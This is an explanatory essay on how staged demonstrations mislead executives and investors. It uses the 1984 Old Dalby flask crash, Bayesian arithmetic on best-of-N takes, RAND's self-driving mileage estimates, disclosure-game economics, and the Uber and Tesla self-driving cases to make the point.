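# How staged demonstrations for executives and investors distort AI development and evaluation

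## What is a staged demonstration, and how does it differ from a test?

In a technology demonstration, someone shows a system to an audience to convince them of what it can do. Robert Boyle did this in seventeenth-century London, working his air pump before select gatherings of gentlemen so that new claims would rest on what witnesses had seen. *Theatres of Failure* (Perriam, 2018) traces the practice from Boyle through the safety displays of the twentieth century to software sales demos. Companies that build AI now show their systems to their own executives, to investors and to the public, often in rooms, on stages and in videos that the companies control.

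A test can look like a demonstration to the audience, but nobody knows its result beforehand, and the people running it record the result whether the system succeeds or fails. If they repeat the test often enough under the conditions of real use, they can also measure reliability, the share of attempts that succeed. In a demonstration, the presenters want a particular result. If a rehearsal goes badly, they can fix something, try again, or drop that part without telling the audience.

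Staging is any control over inputs, setting, attempts, equipment or editing that makes an audience more likely to see a success. This definition is deliberately broad, and includes both charging a robot's battery before the guests arrive and having a hidden colleague control the robot with a joystick.

### The train and the flask

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from demonstrations in a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. On his account, scientists run an experiment when they don't yet know the answer, and put on a demonstration once they are sure of it and want to convince others.

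One of his cases was a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks. It had shown that the flasks met international safety rules mainly by dropping scale models of them. Critics asked whether full-size flasks would behave like the models, but the Board resisted finding out until 1984 because of the cost, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*. On 17 July that year, a 140-tonne locomotive pulling three coaches ran at about 100 mph into a 48-tonne flask lying across the track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, before invited guests and television cameras.

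The flask stayed almost perfectly sealed, losing 0.29 psi of its 100 psi internal pressure, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said on camera that if people doubted this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) opens its account with Marshall's words.

Very little of this can have surprised the people who arranged it. The Board printed its predictions in the papers for the day, CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984). The containment had stayed intact in every scale-model crash. The Board calculated that the peak force from such a locomotive at 90 mph would be about half that of the regulatory drop test, a nine-metre fall onto an unyielding surface. A full-size flask had survived that test in March. The Board also predicted that the force would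 peak fifty thousandths of a second after contact and that everything would be at rest after five seconds. It told its guests that the crash was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise".

Accelerometers and strain gauges on the flask let engineers compare a realistic severe crash with the regulatory drop, but most of what they knew came from other work. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) describes a four-year programme, costing some £4 million, that included the crash alongside model drops, tensile tests on bolts and computer analyses. Those other trials are little known outside engineering, but they were tests in the full sense, and some gave unexpected results. Bolts with a drain hole down the middle stretched less before they failed. Where plate structures buckled or tore, the full-size ones deformed more than small models had predicted.

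An event called a demonstration can work as a test. On 1 December 1984, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration deliberately crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 to try out a fuel additive that they hoped would suppress the fireball. They called the event a demonstration and had prepared for it for more than a year, according to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration*. The aircraft caught fire anyway, partly because it struck the ground differently than planned and partly because the additive was not very effective, according to Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984*.

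A television viewer watching both crashes would have struggled to tell which was which until the fire started. In *Making a show of it*, Räisänen (2025) reviews the sociology of such events and points out that people could dispute whether the flask's survival that day meant it would survive a real accident, and that the public the Board wanted to convince lacked the resources to judge. One remedy in that literature is for different publics to have their own experts examine the demonstration.

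### Ways of staging

Seven methods cover most of the cases. The examples below are invented, and all concern one imaginary company with a robot that folds laundry.

- **Rehearsed inputs.** The robot folds six shirts on stage, the same six that the engineers have practised with for a month.
- **Choice among takes.** A take is one attempt at a demonstration; the company films forty and publishes the one in which no shirt falls on the floor.
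- **Hidden human operators.** An employee in the next room moves the arms with a controller (this is remote operation, which an audience may mistake for autonomy).
- **Suppressed error messages.** The camera loses sight of the shirt, and the screen goes on showing a green "folding" sign.
- **Editing of time or sound.** A fold that took four minutes plays in forty seconds, and nothing on the screen mentions the speed.
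- **A special build.** The robot on stage has better cameras and a much larger computer than the one on sale.
- **A mock-up of something not yet built.** The arms replay a recorded motion, because nobody has written the software that would decide how to fold.

Some of these are ordinary practice. Wagner and Capucciati (1996) designed a demonstration for the software company SunSoft and, in *Demo or Die*, openly called it primarily a marketing tool and not a product. Omissions are harder to spot. Perriam recounts that Catelijne Coopmans, a researcher who joined a medical-imaging company to study it, sometimes saw the company change its demonstrations to hide that features did not exist yet or did not work well enough. Other demonstrations involve hardly any staging. The researcher danah boyd remembered visitors turning up at MIT's Media Lab without warning, so whoever was on the rota had to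 improvise.

### Disclosed and undisclosed staging

Staging deceives when the audience misunderstands what it is watching. If the laundry video is captioned "operated by a person, shown at six times normal speed", viewers can interpret it correctly. It is evidence that the arms and grippers are good enough to fold a shirt, but not evidence about the software. Without the caption, most people would believe that the robot folds laundry by itself at the speed shown.

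Sometimes no caption is needed because both sides know the convention. Wally Smith, who studied demonstrations of business software, compared them to a vacuum-cleaner salesman's visit, an example he took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The householder understands that the salesman is running the machine over the carpet to show how somebody would clean with it, not to clean the house.

In its data pack, the CEGB disclosed a good deal of staging in the flask crash. Steel bars stood in for the fuel, the wagon under the flask was specially made without brakes or wheel assemblies, and the locomotive had a remote starting switch. The flask used in the earlier drop was of a new design that the Board was introducing to replace its older flasks. The Board explained that it chose an unused flask because the workshops that prepared it had no licence to handle radioactive material. According to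 The Railway Magazine, the same flask was then used in the crash. An engineer with these papers could ask whether the missing wheels made the crash easier on the flask, or whether an older flask would have done as well.

The millions who saw the crash on television had no data pack. Disclosure only helps people who receive it in terms they can use, and a convention only protects people who know it. A buyer of business software probably expects some artifice in a sales demo, but someone who sees a robot clip on their phone may not.

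### How much the audience may touch

Outsiders seldom learn which staging methods a company has used, but they can much more easily see how far it lets other people handle the product. After Apple postponed Siri features that it had shown only in a video, the technology writer John Gruber proposed a ranking of "realness" in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025). The audience's control increases at nearly every step of that ranking.

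| Level | What the company allows | What outsiders control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | An announcement or a concept video; nobody outside sees the feature run | Nothing |
| 1 | Company staff operate the product in front of journalists | Their questions |
| 2 | Invited outsiders use it for a limited time, under supervision | Their own hands, within a guided tour |
| 3 | Developers, enthusiasts and journalists run a beta (unfinished) version on their own devices | Inputs, setting and number of attempts |
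| 4 | Anyone can buy or install the finished product | The same, with the version that customers get |

The industry calls Level 0 vaporware. A feature at that level might be nearly finished or only an idea, and Gruber complains that nobody outside the company can tell which.

Level 1 covers a wide range, and Gruber trusts a small briefing more than a stage show. At one such briefing in 2024, an Apple employee used a writing tool to make an email "more friendly". Gruber knew that a language model's output varies between runs, and asked whether every group of journalists had been getting the same text. The employee undid the change and ran the tool again, and a few words came out differently. One question and a second run were enough to give decent evidence that the software was really running.

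The ranking is imperfect because letting people handle a product does not rule out a mock-up. Gruber notes that when Apple let a few journalists try prototype iPhones in 2007, some of the apps were only screenshots. A hidden operator could also go undetected at level 2, since the company still chooses the room and the tasks. The biggest change comes at level 3, where the company no longer controls the inputs or decides which attempts people see.

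### Who watches, and what they decide

*The politics of scaling*, an article on how small trials become arguments for large programmes, lists many possible audiences for demonstrations, including companies, investors, regulators, future users and citizens. Three audiences matter most for AI companies.

Executives decide whether a project continues, how many people it gets and when it ships. They are in the best position to check what they see, because they can ask the team for the record of failed attempts. But they tend to watch demonstrations by people whose jobs depend on those decisions. An organisation can also praise a demonstration without fully believing it. Between 2017 and 2023, the Finnish government ran a programme to build AuroraAI, a system to recommend services to citizens based on their life situation. The programme held four theatrical public events and never produced the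 system. Räisänen reports that evaluators still judged it a success, mainly because of a questionnaire sent to selected participants and allies. Most respondents agreed that concrete results were largely absent and that the programme had felt innovative.

Investors decide whether to put in money, and at what price. A young company usually raises this money in a funding round, selling new shares to a group of investors at an agreed valuation. Investors can ask for documents and independent checks before they pay, but some have not, including backers of the blood-testing company Theranos.

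The public decides what to buy and what to tolerate on its roads and on the railways through its towns. The CEGB staged its crash after members of parliament, trade unionists and local councillors complained that people were not taking in the case for the flasks' safety. The public has the least access of the three audiences and often sees only a film of the demonstration.

AI companies also show all three audiences numbers, mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. The score depends partly on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget the model gets. A benchmark run is a test if nobody knows the score in advance and whoever runs it keeps the result, good or bad. When a company puts a chart of scores on a slide at a product launch, it has already seen the results and chosen which to show,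 so the slide is a demonstration.

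## How much can a successful demonstration tell its audience?

When a robot folds a shirt in front of an audience, and nobody has rigged the demonstration, the audience can be sure that the robot is able to fold a shirt. That settles an existence claim, which is that a system can do something at least once. One success is only weak evidence for the much stronger reliability claim that the system does it nearly every time, because a robot that drops two shirts out of three will still sometimes fold one properly.

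Whether one success is enough depends on the use. It may be enough for a program that searches for mathematical proofs, since a checked proof stays valid and failed searches waste only computing time. But a self-driving car has to get almost every trip right. Executives and investors usually need to know how reliably a system works, and a demonstration mostly shows that it can work at all.

Even the existence claim covers only what happened on the day. The robot folded that shirt, on that table.

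### One take or the best of ten

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose the imaginary laundry robot is either reliable, succeeding 95% of the time, or unreliable, succeeding 30% of the time. A viewer initially gives it a 20% chance of being reliable. The company promises to go ahead with a single public run whatever happens, and the robot succeeds.

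Imagine 1,000 companies in this position. Two hundred have reliable robots, and 190 of those succeed. The other 800 have unreliable robots, and 240 of those succeed. So 190 of the 430 successes come from reliable robots, which is 44%. As a formula:

P(reliable | success) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 0.44

The viewer's confidence has more than doubled, though they should still bet against the robot.

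Now suppose the company films ten takes and publishes the best. An unreliable robot fails all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the company has a success to show 97% of the time. A reliable robot almost always gives it one. Of the 1,000 companies, the 200 with reliable robots and about 777 with unreliable ones can now publish a good video. Seeing one should raise a viewer's estimate of the chance that the robot is reliable only from 20% to about 20.5%.

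| Takes filmed | Chance that an unreliable robot succeeds at least once | Viewer's belief that the robot is reliable, after seeing one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 28% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 20% |

Most of the loss in a demonstration's value as evidence comes from the second and third takes. The viewer's starting belief hardly affects this result. An enthusiast who began at 80% should also stay at about 80% after seeing the best of ten takes.

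Other kinds of staging weaken the evidence in the same way. How strongly a success counts as evidence depends on how much more likely a reliable system is to produce it than an unreliable one (here 95% versus 30%). If the engineers rehearse with the same six shirts until even an unreliable robot folds them 90% of the time, a single unselected success raises the viewer's estimate of the chance that the robot is reliable only from 20% to 21%.

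The viewer would have learned more from failures. Seeing one unselected failure should lower their estimate of the probability that the robot is reliable from 20% to below 2%, but companies tend to leave such takes out. The full record of all ten takes would nearly settle whether the robot is reliable, since a reliable robot averages nine or ten successes and an unreliable one averages three. The company has that record, but withholds almost all the information in it by publishing only the best take.

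An audience can recover some of the lost information by asking for another run on the spot. If each run is a fresh trial, a second unselected success would raise the 44% to 71%, and a third to 89%.

### Twenty clean runs

Suppose the company does better and runs the robot 20 times in front of witnesses, counts every run, and sees no failures. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 20 runs, that is about 15%.

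If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule estimates the largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time, which is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Solving the equation exactly for 20 runs gives 13.9%.

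So after 20 perfect folds, the robot might still be dropping one shirt in seven. The company would need 59 clean runs in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the robot succeeds at least 95% of the time. The shortcut breaks down for very small n, but the exact equation still works. By that equation, one flawless demonstration rules out, at the same confidence, only systems that fail more than 95% of the time.

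Medicine has the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* is a statistical reminder to surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. It explains a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial has had. They also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Subgroups matter in demonstrations too. If only four of the 20 shirts were dark, the exact limit on the failure rate for dark shirts is 53%.

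The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate can be far below it. The drug-safety article warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to form a starting belief and then updating it, as in the robot example, because that information matters a great deal when nobody has yet seen a failure. For example, the flask crash at Old Dalby, taken alone as one success in one trial, established almost nothing about reliability. The engineers' confidence came from their other tests and calculations.

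### 275 million miles

When failures are rare and deadly, the number of trials becomes enormous. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the same equation with miles as the trials:

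C = 1 − Rⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

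This is a best case, because it assumes perfect driving and would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to answer harder questions, and did the same for injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
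| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take far fewer miles to measure. The smaller the improvement over human drivers, the more miles it takes to show. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

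Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were on the road.

This is roughly what has happened. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the robotaxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles without a driver. In June Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take over 50 years. Reaching 275 million miles satisfies the RAND calculation only if nobody dies along the way. The comparison is also uneven,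 because the rate of 1.09 covers all American roads, while analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban ones.

Much less driving has already produced useful results for more common failures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was relatively small.

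Small samples can also make a company look better than it is. In Atlanta, Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where it would have expected human drivers to have about 1.2 over the same distance. But if its cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had no such crashes there about 30% of the time.

### Many runs on one route

All of this arithmetic assumes independent trials under the conditions of real use. Runs on one rehearsed route fall short on both counts.

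Suppose a car always succeeds on some routes and always fails on others. Repeating a route then adds no information, so 20 clean runs on one route count as a single trial. The ceiling on the share of routes the car can't handle is therefore 95%, rather than the 14% it would be after 20 independent trials.

Real cars are less extreme, because traffic and weather vary between runs. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview many people in one street. They divide the number of observations, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same place. This correction is only a rough guide for rare failures, but under it, 20 runs on the same route give about as much information as two independent runs if the correlation is 0.5, and about as much as seven if it is 0.1.

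A company also doesn't pick its route at random. Its engineers probably chose roads where the car already did well, then fixed whatever went wrong in rehearsal. Their 20 clean runs are decent evidence of how the car will do on that route, but poor evidence of how it will do elsewhere, even one street over. Evidence about the route is all a customer needs if the product is a shuttle that will never leave it.

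Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND inference also assumes that the system and the way people use it don't change. If the engineers rewrite part of the software after the fifteenth of twenty runs, they have five clean runs of the new version, plus some indirect evidence from the old one.

### Why doesn't silence give the company away?

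A viewer might try to get around this problem by reasoning that a company with a good record would publish it, so a company that publishes nothing must have a bad one. Two economists developed this argument in 1981, and it works well under their assumptions.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from zero to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to state the true number, even when it is low.

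Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has a known number of facts about a product and can hide but not falsify them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything.

In the case of the laundry robot, suppose everyone knows that the company filmed ten takes. If it shows one success, viewers assume the other nine takes failed. A company with eight successes doesn't want viewers to think it had only one, so it shows all eight. A company with any other number of successes has the same reason to show them all, so viewers learn the true count even if no law requires disclosure.

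Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, much as a company picks benchmark scores for a slide. A buyer who knows how many facts there are can allow for this by assuming that the rest are no better than the least favourable one shown.

The argument holds only if viewers are that suspicious and know how much the company could have shown. Milgrom made the second condition explicit. In his model the buyer can verify even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and he left aside the case where nobody can check how many facts the seller knows.

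For most demonstrations, outsiders can't check how many attempts were made, so a company that filmed ten takes and shows one success looks exactly like a company that tried once and succeeded. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several models in which full disclosure fails for this reason, and describes a similar problem with investment records. If investors don't know how long a trading strategy ran privately before its launch, the seller can drop the bad early returns and pretend that the record is shorter. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models a sender who can prove each result shown but can't prove that there were no others. Uncut footage has the same limitation, because it can show that a take was genuine but not that it was the only one.

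Uncertainty about the number of takes hurts honest companies. Suppose the viewer in the Bayes example thinks the company is equally likely to have filmed one take or ten. After seeing a success, they should put the chance that the robot is reliable at 28%. If they knew the company had filmed only one take, they should put it at 44%, but the company has no way to prove that.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run others in secret, publishing only the results that help. One of their examples can be restated as an investment decision. An investor puts in nothing if the chance that a product works is below one third, $2 million if it is between one third and two thirds, and $3 million if it is higher. A public test leaves the chance at one half, so the company can expect $2 million. But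 it could then run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if the product passes, hoping to get $3 million if it does and $2 million otherwise. The investor can anticipate this. If they think it 60% likely that the company was able to run such a test, the absence of a second result should lower their estimate from 50% to 29%, and they invest nothing, even if the company never ran a secret test.

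A duty to report results doesn't always remove the doubt. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit results to American regulators within one year. Only 40.9% met the deadline.

In their model the problem disappears if the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments, because the sender can then run that many and disclose them all, even if some are uninformative. Similarly, if everyone knows that a robot company had the hall for one afternoon, with time for at most five runs, the company could show all five.

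## How did demonstrations for executives change the engineering of self-driving cars?

If a chief executive will judge a project by one ride, the engineers have a reason to build a car that does well on that ride. The two best-known cases come from Uber and Tesla. Uber's self-driving unit was preparing a ride for the company's new chief executive when one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and some insiders have linked the preparations to the death. At Tesla, engineers made a film because the chief executive asked for one.

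### Uber's planned ride

When Dara Khosrowshahi took over Uber in 2017, he inherited a self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), that cost between $600 million and $1 billion a year and lagged well behind its competitors. News reports suggested that he should close it. In November 2018, Business Insider published an account of what the unit did next, based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal emails and documents.

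The unit's leaders feared for the project and for their own jobs, which paid directors around $1 million a year. They planned to take Khosrowshahi on a ride in about April 2018, which employees called "Dara's ride", and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of that year. In November 2017 a member of the product team sent a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics". The document allowed one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration.

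That was a demanding target for this car. Engineers said it sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for solid objects and stopped in the road, though Uber said it stopped only for real branches. Every week the software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems, some minor and some serious.

Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

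On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars, a modified Volvo, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Uber grounded its fleet, and Khosrowshahi's ride never took place on public roads.

Several of Business Insider's sources also blamed bonuses that rewarded some employees for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had been eligible for such bonuses and that it had ended them.

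### Did the planned ride cause the crash?

Uber insiders disagreed about whether the company turned off the car's emergency braking to please Khosrowshahi, though the two-day gap before Herzberg's death suggests that it did and that she died as a result. Some thought the unit's leaders wanted him to believe the car was further along than it was. Others saw less intention in it and described teams that didn't know what other teams had disabled.

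In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason. A car that brakes hard for something that isn't there can startle the drivers behind it, so they decided to leave real emergencies to the human operator at the wheel. Other details fit this explanation. The "bad experience" target applied to a demonstration that was apparently about a year away, so meeting it didn't require changing the cars that week. Uber also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that month, so a rough ride would no longer have bothered any passengers.

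The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the braking rule in more detail. When the software detected a hazard that called for hard braking, it waited one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. If the danger remained, it braked at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms.

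The car's log covers the last few seconds before it hit Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path, outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
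| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators had met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them to expect some.

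The braking rule probably made the crash worse. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had braked at its permitted maximum as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. This is a best case, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. But the software had already lost 4.4 seconds because it failed to classify her reliably, and the emails about emergency braking do not explain that delay.

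Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), the company first said this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which sounds like a wish for a smooth ride. The final report gives two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

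After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. It also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The technical obstacles were real, but Uber overcame them within nine months once it focused on them.

A third decision came too early to be a response to the November document. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Brad Templeton's 4brad blog post, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, linked this cut to the big demonstration. Business Insider reported only that the cut let Uber log more miles without hiring more people, and Uber gave investigators much the same explanation. Uber may have begun planning for a demonstration before the document,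 but nobody has shown that this planning led to the cut.

The cut mattered because the lone operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. None of its findings mentions a demonstration, but the investigators were looking for missing safeguards and didn't need to determine what else the managers had been considering.

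Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* has a transcript of a staff meeting held days after the first article. At the meeting, Khosrowshahi admitted mistakes in how Uber had developed and tested its cars, but said the article was not "a true reflection" of what had happened in the unit.

The planned demonstrations probably shifted some attention at Uber away from safety. They gave engineers a numerical target for comfort at a time when the unit had no safety division and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. Some engineers who had been working on safety problems told Business Insider that they were aghast at the new priority. But there is no good evidence that Herzberg would have lived without that shift.

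In the comments under his 4brad post, Templeton acknowledged that Uber may never have had emergency braking that worked well enough to use, in which case there was little to disable. But he said the leaks made it more likely that Uber had a usable version and turned it down for the sake of its demonstrations.

### Tesla's 2016 film

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute film of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway, then parking, while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. According to an opening caption, he was there only "for legal reasons". Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

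In a July 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who worked on the film as an engineer and later ran Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the team made it. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, he said that Musk had asked for the film and that the car used a 3D map to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. He also said that drivers had to take control in test runs, and that the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody in the driver's seat. *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) notes that neither the film nor the company's public comments mentioned any of this.

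Tesla's filings with California's motor vehicle department give some idea of how many failures the film left out. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, reports that Tesla drove 550 miles in automated mode in 2016, 530 of them in October, in the days before the film's release. Drivers took over about once every 2.94 miles.

Suppose those interventions came at random. The chance of driving ten miles without one would then be

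e^(−10/2.94) ≈ 0.033

or about one in thirty. The 530 miles leave room for 53 ten-mile drives, so the team could have expected one or two clean ones. Interventions don't really come at random, and the engineers were presumably fixing things as they went. Still, the film looks much like the best of many takes.

The filing also shows that about 96% of the automated driving Tesla reported in California that year took place in the run-up to the film. Stumpf cites a Bloomberg report that Musk asked engineers to hard-code some features, meaning to write instructions for this particular drive, and planned to bring some of them to customers later. Tesla's customers didn't have the 3D map either. Some of the team's work therefore went into getting a car to drive one road. It is harder to say how much this delayed the product, since Tesla may also have been testing in other ways or outside California.

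Elluswamy's defence was that the film was never meant to show what customers could buy in 2016. Its purpose, he testified, was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". This is a reasonable use of a demonstration, and companies film prototypes all the time. But a clean run with a map of the route proves only that a car can drive that route with a map. To show that Tesla could build the same ability into cars without such maps, the team would have needed to film a car without one. The caption also said, in the present tense, that the car was driving itself. (Whether Tesla's marketing broke the law is a separate question, which regulators and courts have taken up.)

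### The boss's commute

Musk also saw Tesla's software at work every time he drove home. A July 2024 Business Insider report, summarised by Electrek (2024), drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one of them anonymous. They said that workers meticulously scrutinised images and clips from Musk's cars, and that data from high-profile drivers such as YouTubers got "VIP" treatment when Tesla looked for problems to fix in Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance software it sells to customers.

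The number of sources makes it fairly likely that the practice existed, but the size of its effect is much less certain. Measuring it would require comparing how often drivers intervene on the favoured roads and on similar roads elsewhere. Engineers also have ordinary reasons to look closely at a demanding user's complaints, and a fix for one awkward junction may help at others like it.

If the effect was large, it undermined a kind of evidence that usually deserves more trust than a company film. A YouTuber driving their own car through their own town seems to be near the top of Gruber's ranking of "realness". But if the company has already worked on the roads around that YouTuber's house, the drive is closer to a rehearsed one, even though the YouTuber hasn't staged anything. Musk's daily drives would likewise have given him an unusually good impression of a product that worked less well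 for most customers.

### Tesla's driverless cars and its investors

In January 2025 Musk promised an unsupervised version of FSD in Texas within the year. Fortune (2025) noted that he had once predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. This time he cited data that drivers had volunteered about their highway miles. The data at least came from ordinary use, but highways are easier to drive than city streets, and volunteers are not a random sample.

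Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin that June. It invited the first riders, many of whom ran social media channels about the company, and put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Investors could now see more than a film, but Tesla still chose the area and the first riders.

In the summer of 2026, Tesla said on its second-quarter earnings call that its fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. This record is weak evidence that the cars drive better than people, because at the national crash rate that RAND used in 2016, human drivers would have about an even chance of covering the same distance without a reported crash.

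The word "notable" weakens the claim further, because Tesla decided which incidents counted. That same month, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more crash reports Tesla had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. One was officially a "remote operator collision". The reports don't necessarily contradict what Tesla told investors, since its figure covered only unsupervised miles and incidents it considered notable. But an investor who heard only the earnings call would have had a more favorable impression than one who also read the regulator's files.

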